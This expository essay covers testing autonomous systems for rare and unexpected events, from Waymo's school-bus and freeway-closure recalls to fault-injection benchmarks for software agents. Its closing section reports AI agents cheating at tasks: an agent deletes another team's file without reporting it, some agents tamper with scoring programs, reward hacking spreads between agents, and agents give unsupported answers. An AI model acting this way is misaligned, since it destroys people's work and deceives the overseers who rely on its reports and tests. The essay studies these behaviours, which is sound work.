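Recordings do contain some evidence about what is missing from them. If engineers keep meeting types of event that they have seen only once before, there are probably many more that they have not seen at all. The Good-Turing rule turns this into an estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing; ecologists use it to judge how much of an area's wildlife they have yet to find. If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among N recorded events, then

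share of future events that will be of new types ≈ N₁ / N

So if 200 of 10,000 recorded events are of types seen once, about 2 percent of future events will be of new types.

To see why, take a type that makes up a small share p of all events. The chance that it occurs exactly once among N events is N·p·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance that it is absent from all N and then turns up as the next event is p·(1 − p)ᴺ. Dividing the first expression by N makes the two almost equal. Adding up over all types gives the rule, which doesn't require knowing how many types there are or how common each one is. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out the rule's worst-case mean-squared error for a given sample size and number of possible types.

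The 2 percent is a share of events, which could be spread over a few hundred types or a hundred thousand, and those types could be harmless or deadly. This share falls as further recording adds new types to the database.

The rule assumes that events are independent draws from a world that does not change, and traffic fits neither assumption well. If thirty recorded cars pass the same overturned lorry, that type appears thirty times instead of once, so it no longer counts toward N₁ and the estimate is too low. This would be a serious problem with data such as highD, where each vehicle is treated in turn as the ego vehicle and the same incident can appear from several positions. Counting each incident only once would help. The assumption of an unchanging world is harder to satisfy, since a new kind of scooter, or a new city, can bring in types that were not present when and where the data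 was recorded.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) calculate how many events engineers must record before a scenario type of a given frequency would almost certainly have appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, like finding how many random stickers it takes to complete an album. The researchers take the frequencies of the known types, add one hypothetical unseen type, and simulate random draws until every type has come up. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many draws are enough in, say, 99 percent of cases.

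One of their examples is an invented motorway dataset with 50,000 events and 45 known types. Catching a type that makes up one event in 10,000 takes 46,561 events, so the engineers could stop collecting data. If they also care about types that make up one event in 100,000, they need 512,982 events and have to keep collecting. The number of known types has little effect on these totals, since most of the events are needed to catch the rarest type. For the one-in-10,000 type, the zero-failure formula from the first section gives almost the same answer, −ln(0.01) / 0.0001 ≈ 46,052.

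A database can meet this criterion while still missing a good deal. Suppose that traffic also includes 1,000 types that each make up one event in 100,000. A recording of 50,000 events would miss about 607 of them. Each is too rare to matter to an engineer who has set the limit at one in 10,000, but together they make up 0.6 percent of future events. The Good-Turing rule estimates this share from the number of types recorded exactly once. About 303 of the 1,000 types would be, and 303 divided by 50,000 is also 0.6 percent. Both calculations use the same event counts, so an engineer who does one may as well do the other.

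Both methods also depend on how broadly a type is defined. Types can be so narrow that every event is new, such as one for each combination of speed and distance, or so broad that they cover all driving and no event is new. Roßberg and colleagues use a neural network to sort the highD recordings into different numbers of categories, and describe a trade-off between how well the categories fit and how much data is needed to call them complete. More data also doesn't help if it is all of the same kind. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in the mountains.

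### Two worlds with the same failure rate

The benefit of finding and fixing unexpected events depends on how many kinds there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In each, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers drive it a billion miles, nearly four times the distance Waymo had reported by June 2026.

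| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types seen | practically all, about ten times each | about 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

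In the world with 100,000 types, the developers meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of driving, almost all of them different, and fix every one. The 99 percent of types that they have not met still produce 0.99 surprises per million miles. The average distance between surprises therefore rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, which makes the car 1 percent safer.

Developers can use the Good-Turing rule to tell which of these two cases they are in well before the billion miles are up. The surprise rate alone isn't enough, because after 100 million miles they will have had about 100 surprises in either case. If there are 100 types, about 37 will have occurred exactly once, so the next surprise has a 37 percent chance of being new. If there are 100,000, nearly all of the 100 surprises will be of types seen only once. To use the rule, the developers would have to notice each surprise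 and agree on which ones are alike.

Real traffic probably lies somewhere between these extremes, with some types far more common than others. Testing would then bring large improvements at first, as developers fix the common types, and smaller ones later. Koopman was not certain of the distribution either, and one of the slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures.

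TNO's experience is some evidence for the heavy tail. In the StreetWise report, de Gelder and colleagues say that it is not uncommon to encounter a new scenario even after millions of kilometres. They consider it impossible for a single organization to build a sufficiently complete collection for a large ODD, such as one covering several EU countries, so they propose that organizations share scenarios. Manufacturers guard their sensor data closely, but an extracted scenario contains nothing confidential about the car that recorded it. SUNRISE has been developing a way to search several databases at once.

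Sharing would greatly improve geographical coverage, since one company's test cars may drive in the mountains and another's in the flatlands. It would help much less with a tail as heavy as the one in Koopman's second example. If ten developers each drove a billion miles and pooled their findings, they would see about 10 percent of the 100,000 types, and the interval between surprises would rise to about 1.1 million miles.

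### One entry for many events

A complete database would be of limited use if nobody could run all the tests. Validating an automated motorway system by distance would take about 6 billion kilometres of driving, according to *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) calculated that matching the distance such a validation requires would take about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could feasibly simulate.

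Amersbach and Winner expect that other methods of reducing the effort could close the tenfold gap, and faster computers have presumably narrowed it since 2019. They also mention two problems that faster computers do not solve, the lack of representative scenario catalogs and of good enough simulation models for sensors.

Defenders of scenario databases reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a database does not need an entry for every event. With parameter ranges, one entry for cut-ins covers all 2,992 in the highD recordings and countless unrecorded ones. According to TNO's report, the variations are practically infinite, but most are easy to recognize. Engineers can also combine existing categories without waiting for a camera to record the combination. For example, the report suggests a separate category for a cut-in after which the other vehicle brakes, the case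 that falls between two of the EU's numerical rules.

The reply to Koopman's example is that the 100,000 types may be variations on a hundred or so categories. If repairing the car's response to one variation also repaired its response to the rest of the category, testing would work. How far repairs carry over probably differs between parts of the car. For the path-planning software, a cut-in at 21 metres is much like one at 20 metres, so a repair that makes the car leave more room in one case will do so in the other.

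Completeness is less plausible for the software that recognizes what is on the road. A category for crossing pedestrians would normally have parameters for their speed and position but not for the color of their clothes, which mattered for the system that had trouble with people in yellow. By the SUNRISE review's definition, a scenario without the color would be incomplete for that system, but its developers had no reason to think of color until they saw the system fail. StreetWise would not have helped them, because object-level data record only that a pedestrian is there, which is what the system failed to detect. TNO says its method concentrates on the car's control and decision logic, and leaving out appearance is reasonable for that purpose.

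Repairs may not even work for the situation they are meant to fix. Koopman suspects this is a particular problem with end-to-end machine learning, in which one system learns the whole task from camera image to steering, because it can be hard to find training data that will correct an unwanted behavior. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

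## Waymo's failures with school buses and closed freeway lanes

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped, including oncoming drivers if the road is undivided. Any American scenario catalog would obviously include this situation, and Waymo's software already had a response to it. Yet Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses until at least March 2026, despite a software update, a recall and a school district's attempt to help train them. The cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes followed a similar course.

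### A car that stopped and then drove on

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier incidents as high.

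The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its school bus cameras. The district had heard nothing about Waymo from its bus drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, as it told Waymo in a letter now in NHTSA's files. In one case, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

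Waymo explained the cause in December, when it recalled the software. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and no car had to go to a workshop because Waymo updates its own fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software had long included features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way.

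A test of the obvious catalog entry could easily miss this fault. The car stopped at first, so it would have passed a test that only required it to stop. To catch the fault, a test would have to keep the bus stopped with its arm out for long enough, and perhaps place it where the car seemed to be in the bus's way. Waymo does not publish its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran such a test on the new release.

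Waymo's own monitoring detected an event on 22 September, and in October engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the fault. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after validation it described as successful. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### What the update left unrepaired

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students use the buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so. Waymo refused the district's request because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus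 passing* (2025).

The district's attempt to help Waymo train the cars, which Koopman cites, did not work either. More training data can supply images of lights and stop arms from many angles, but it would do less to fix a fault in how the software ranks priorities. Even the images are hard to learn from, because the same sign can have different meanings. Koopman points out that a stop arm means "wait" only when it is extended, that a crossing guard's paddle counts only when it is held out, and that a student may have a stop sign on a backpack.

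By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a person whom an automated vehicle asks for help in an unclear situation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that an empty Waymo car met a bus picking up students in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked the assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

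The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and a person made the mistake. The system can fail in several ways in the situation a catalog entry describes, and fixing one leaves the others. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, but has not yet determined why.

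Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a clean record on the buses' cameras would be. Those cameras, however, cover only one district. Neither count can be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, which is not public.

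### Into the cones, twice

According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeways partly by generating synthetic scenarios that varied the behavior of its own car, the actions of other road users and the surroundings. It also worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol. Road works are common on freeways.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away even if they couldn't recognize cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane and into active road works. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo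 says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

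The problem had returned by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, a car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other city.

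The June filing lists thirteen events, and Waymo reported eleven in the autumn, so the June remedy was not enough. The counts don't show whether it helped, because neither comes with the number of freeway miles driven.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, covering both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The larger number is more plausible, since 3,871 is also the figure from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation.

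| Recall | Vehicles | State of the remedy at the end of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Update finished in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Update finished in June; closed-lane incidents again from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No final software fix; the cars stay off freeways |
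| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November |

### Why a longer list would not have been enough

Lengthening a catalog helps most when a scenario is missing from it, which may have been the case in Waymo's recall for manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Perhaps nobody at Waymo had thought of an officer disappearing from view halfway through an instruction. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the company's catalog, and Waymo could reasonably reply that it had listed officers and obstructed views separately.

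In other cases, the developers know of the situation and the car still handles it badly. Waymo knew about closed lanes by June at the latest, because it had described them in a recall. Floods are another example. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. Adding "flooded lane" to a catalog would not fix that fault, although running the test would reveal it.

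Other failures came from familiar things in a new combination. Yielding to a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, and they conflicted only after a change to a third part of the software. Some of the cars in the Bay Area apparently drove between the cones because the software ranked another hazard as more urgent. A catalog that tests hazards one at a time covers none of these conflicts. Fifty kinds of hazard form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the software needs a sensible order of priority for each.

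The remaining cause is that Waymo's cars run the same software. A confusing row of cones might mislead one human driver in a thousand, but if it misleads one Waymo car, it may well mislead the next. Twelve of the thirteen events in the June filing happened on two days. The mileage arithmetic in the first section treats every mile as independent, and such clusters violate that assumption.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a much larger cluster of failures. Traffic lights went dark in a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the jams. Waymo said afterwards that its cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm, and so many asked at once that the answers came late.

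A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 10 remote assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car needs help once every two hours, about four assistants are busy on average. If the traffic lights then go out and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can still give only 20 answers a minute. Each car gets one every 50 minutes, so it spends 45 of those minutes waiting. A test with one car at one dark intersection would pass because an assistant would be free. The scenario has to include the whole fleet and the people who support it to reveal the problem.

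### Koopman's case for human help

Koopman argues that developers will probably not be able to train cars on every edge case in the foreseeable future. Software trained only on dry roads and rain may treat a damp road as either one, and it has no basis for handling ice. More data would help with both. Other situations are missing from the training data because they are rare. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which would probably not include a million-dollar prize, even though people care most about the big prizes. Many combinations of ordinary things are also local, such as a street closed for a foot race. The world keeps changing, and retraining sometimes fails, as it apparently did in Austin.

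The strength of this argument depends on how heavy the tail of rare events is, which nobody has measured well. Koopman also weakens it by making it partly true by definition. Apart from equipment defects, Koopman counts any mistake by an automated car as an edge case, meaning something the car had too little training on. The first school bus recall fits this definition poorly, because Waymo attributed the fault to conflicting priorities and its remedy changed which of them came first.

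Koopman thinks the industry has already accepted the practical conclusion, since robotaxi companies use remote assistants for situations their cars can't resolve. Using remote assistants this way is safe only if four conditions hold.

The car has to request help when it needs it. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for. The cars that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix had not recognized the signs, so the signs did not trigger a request for help.

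The assistant also has to understand the situation, which can mean looking back at what happened before the request. For example, a live camera image may not show whether a pedestrian lying on the ground tripped or was hit by the car. On 12 January the assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus that had its lights flashing and its arms out. The NTSB has not yet said what the assistant could see.

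A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a situation, and then needs enough control over the car to act. An empty car that has stopped for a bus can wait that long, but a car on a freeway at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds and would be far into a construction zone before an answer came. Remote help is therefore suitable when the car can safely stop, and even then only if there are enough staff. Koopman urges companies to plan for surges in demand from power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes.

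Finally, companies have to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't catch them. The January case might be an exception, since Waymo could make the car stay put whenever its sensors still detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. But a false detection could then leave the car stuck behind a parked bus.

Koopman goes too far in claiming that every incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. In January 2026, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called emergency services afterwards. Better remote assistance would hardly have prevented the collision, though one can describe it as a lack of time for the assistant to act. Software agents can also hand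 unclear cases to a person, and there is usually more time to do so.

### Fewer crashes all the same

Waymo's cars can fail at scenarios that any catalog would include and still crash much less often than people do. The company's injury figures in the first section show an 82 percent reduction, or about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020 over the distance its cars had driven by June 2026. Rivers also mentions Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. These comparisons come from Waymo, and the injury figures end before the closed-lane incidents of the autumn, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

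A crash rate is an average over everything the cars do, so common situations dominate it. A driver that never gets tired or looks at a phone avoids many ordinary crashes. Illegally passing school buses barely affects the average. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. The 24 violations in Austin would then add 0.0024 expected injuries to a total of about 180. Doubling or ending these violations would not visibly change Waymo's crash rate.

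This is a fair point in Waymo's defense, because it suggests that the violations have done little harm so far compared with the crashes the cars have avoided. For the same reason, the crash rate can't show that the cars are safe around school buses. Counts of violations are better suited to that question because they record how often the car exposed somebody to danger, even when nothing happened. Koopman attributes those harmless outcomes to luck, which he says "doesn't scale."

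A regulator needs to look at both injury rates and individual incidents. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so injury rates alone would have given California little reason to act. If it had considered only the incidents, it might have banned the cars altogether and lost the reduction in ordinary crashes. California removed freeways from the operational design domain and left the cars on city streets, which is a sensible response to a known hazard that the developer has twice failed to fix.

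## Tests that confront software agents with unexpected events

Developers usually evaluate a software agent with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. In most benchmarks, the agent's environment works as expected, so an agent can score well at buying train tickets without encountering a confirmation page that fails to load. Researchers have added unexpected events either by injecting faults from a list or by having a language model invent events while the test runs.

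Fault injection is older than software agents. Netflix deliberately caused failures in its live systems with tools it called the Simian Army, a practice now known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to agents. Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, so a fault list can have the same gaps as a scenario catalog.

### Breaking the connection to a website

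*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy, a program that all the traffic passes through, between the agent and the website. Web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the agent and another to the site, and decrypts everything in between. It can then pass a page on unchanged, hold it back or replace it. Testers use a configuration file to specify the fault and when it occurs, such as on the third visit to a certain page or at random moments. They don't have to change the agent or the site, so they can use WAREX with existing benchmarks, even ones whose code is not public.

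The experiments used three main faults. To simulate a network error, the proxy waits ten seconds and then shows an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the code 500, which signals a failure on the site's server. To simulate a script delay, it holds back the JavaScript for ten seconds, so some buttons and images are missing or don't work. A person would probably reload the page in all three cases.

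Kara and colleagues tested agents on tasks from three benchmarks: 660 from WebArena, which has imitation sites such as a shop and a forum; 112 from REAL, which has copies of well-known sites such as Amazon; and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites. Each benchmark had its own agent, but all the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed with and without an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

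| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

The agents mostly gave up when they met an error. On WebArena, they took about three steps per task after a network error instead of nearly thirteen, and reported the task as infeasible. Server errors hurt the WebVoyager agent less, probably because its developers had built it to go to Google when it met an error.

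On WebArena, the instruction to refresh recovered between two fifths and half of the lost success. On REAL, it made no clear difference for network errors, since the two results, 3.6 and 4.5 percent, represent four and five tasks. The paper's figures for the near-complete recovery on WebVoyager are inconsistent. The gain for server errors is 0.25 percent in the text but 11 percentage points in the table.

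Where the instruction worked, the agent could evidently reload a page but hadn't done so. Such a fault is easy to fix once someone has listed it, but the fix can cause harm elsewhere. Reloading is right when a shop's front page fails to load, though it may be wrong just after the agent has submitted card details, because the agent could pay twice. A benchmark that checks only the agent's answer or the address of the final page would not detect the second payment.

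The script delays showed that results can depend on parts of the agent other than the model. Agents that controlled the browser with a program called Playwright did notably worse once the delay exceeded five seconds, while the one that used Selenium, a similar program, coped with delays of up to thirty seconds. Kara and colleagues also tested a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and sent anyone who accepted to an unrelated prank site. GPT-4o clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks. One agent continued its shopping task on the prank site by searching for a laptop there.

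These agents were weak even when nothing went wrong, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents fail today. The proxy would work just as well with a newer agent.

### Faults in the proportions that people report

WAREX's designers chose faults from earlier studies of web failures but did not try to reproduce how often each one occurs. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the proportion of each fault on data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of reported problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and used a language model to classify them. About a quarter described a failure.

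Of the failures they used, 71 percent were explicit errors, in which the tool returns an error message. Another 19 percent were wrong or malformed results with no error message, and 10 percent were results that came late or never. Only 261 of 14,829 failures, or 1.8 percent, did not fit one of the six types. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because "explicit error" is about as broad a category as "driving on a motorway".

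The proportions also reflect which faults people report. People rarely report a fault that disappears when they try again, and 91 percent of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the mix a stress profile, which does not measure how often tools fail in use.

They then ran 25 tasks with this mix of faults, using three agent frameworks and two sizes of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run. Another model graded the results. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than nine runs in ten, so a user would usually have received what looked like a finished answer. The 120-billion-parameter model was no more robust than the 20-billion-parameter one.

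Part of this fall was unavoidable. If a tool is permanently broken and has no replacement, the best an agent can do is tell the user, which presumably scores badly on task completion. An agent can also score well with an unsupported answer. In 6 percent of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from the tools it should have used. In some of these runs, it never called a tool, so no fault could occur.

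*AgentCheck* (2026) separates faults that an agent can easily notice from ones that it can't. It changes what a tool returns in twelve ways, and its five test agents used versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, they passed 92 percent of the tests in which the tool itself failed, but only 48 percent of those with bad data. Bad data is harder to notice than an error message because it can look valid, as an outdated timetable does. The agents handled visible errors much better than GPT-4o did in WAREX, but they called tools directly and did not have to navigate a broken page.

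Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. A larger model was no more robust than a smaller one, which is a reason not to assume they will, but that comparison involved two models of the same family.

### Pop-ups, permissions and low batteries

Many agents work through a graphical user interface (GUI), which means that they look at a screen and click on things like a person. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, recorded volunteers using websites and desktop programs, most of them Chinese, and found seven common kinds of anomaly:

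- an action that has no effect
- an unexpected login page
- a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out
- an advertisement that covers the page
- a request to accept cookies
- a page that keeps loading
- a lost network connection

Two hundred of the dataset's 5,318 tasks contain an unexpected event. An agent can respond by waiting or by asking a human for help, as a robotaxi does when it calls a remote assistant.

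The test is a series of recorded screenshots. For each one, the agent must name the next action and where to click, and it passes a task only if every step matches the recording. UI-TARS, a model trained for this kind of work, completed 21.6 percent of a sample of normal tasks and 4.7 percent of the abnormal ones. GPT-4o completed 0.3 percent of the normal tasks and none of the abnormal ones. Its failure on the abnormal tasks is weak evidence of how it handles anomalies, because it could rarely locate where to click. In those tasks it still chose the right action in 55 percent of steps, more than any other model tested.

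When a login page suddenly appeared on the classified-ads site 58.com, the agent UI-TARS tried to click back to the site, which would only have brought up the login page again. Yang and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead agents to delete things or enter passwords repeatedly.

The researchers also name two gaps in their work. The seven categories leave out compound failures, such as one login prompt leading to another, and actions for which the agent lacks permission. Each task also has only one correct path, so an agent that closed an advertisement in a different but equally good way would fail. A third problem is that the researchers looked for common anomalies. The Good-Turing rule uses the number of types that appeared only once among the volunteers to estimate how many more exist, and the paper does not give that number.

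Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *D-GARA* that tests using screenshots can't show what follows from a wrong choice, because the next screenshot puts the agent back on the correct path. Their own test runs on a live Android system, with 152 tasks in eight popular apps. The software reads the text on the screen and interrupts the agent when certain words appear. For example, if a map app shows at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", a request for permission to use the phone's location pops up. Accepting takes the agent to the settings page and refusing closes the app, so the agent has to find its way back in either case. It can take any route, because success depends only on the app's final state.

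The interruptions fall into five groups: low battery or overheating, network changes, crashes, permission requests, and nuisances such as update prompts. The task counts below are calculated from percentages that Chen and colleagues published.

| Model | Completed without interruption | Completed with interruption | Completed both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 90 |
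| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 56 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 37 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 36 |

The paper's main measure of robustness divides the last column by the first, which gives 74 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for UI-TARS. This exaggerates the effect of interruptions. UI-TARS completed 23 tasks only when interrupted, and since an interruption such as a battery warning should rarely make a task easier, most of these successes were probably luck. If so, luck also explains some of the 40 tasks it completed only without an interruption, and repeating each task several times would show how many. The drop for AgentCPM, from 91 tasks to 41, is too large for luck to explain.

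Chen and colleagues noticed that agents often got past an interruption by choosing "Close". When they removed that option and left only "Install Now", the share of tasks the agents still completed fell from 96 to 41 percent for Qwen and from 82 to 9 percent for AgentCPM. Both versions are update prompts, so a list with one entry for update prompts could include only the easy one. As with the cut-in, you can tell little from the outline of the event about how hard it is.

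After one crash, GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the search term, apparently because its record of past actions showed that it had already typed it. A test that ended when the app reopened would have counted this as a successful recovery.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss which interruptions their five groups omit. Network changes and battery or heat warnings make up 71 percent of the test. The researchers say this share reflects how often people encounter these interruptions, but they cite no measurements.

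### A fixed list of chances to cheat

A situation can also be difficult because it offers the agent a shortcut the user would not want. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

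*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is asked to free up space in file storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it. This counts as cheating, as does tampering with the scoring program.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. A fixed list suits this kind of comparison because every model faces the same situations. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences are much weaker evidence. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so its exact rank is uncertain.

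An average can hide a weakness in one kind of situation. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent. A company that uses agents mainly for that kind of task would see it cheat in 20 percent of runs.

The results are even weaker evidence about situations that are not on the list. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and these were a random sample of everything agents do, the model could still cheat in up to about 11 percent of all situations, by the zero-failure bound. Repeating each scenario more often wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because there would still be only 25 scenarios. They are also not a random sample, since Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to give agents opportunities to cheat. The real rate could therefore be much lower than the score, or it could be higher for jobs that nobody thought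 of.

Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in the models' training data. This is a good defense against training models to the test, much as a carmaker might tune brakes for a published test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the list leaves out.

Any list of tests for single agents would miss cheating that spreads from one agent to another, which Vaid (2026) documented in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents in all, the agents worked on shared problems and could see each other's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those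 with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

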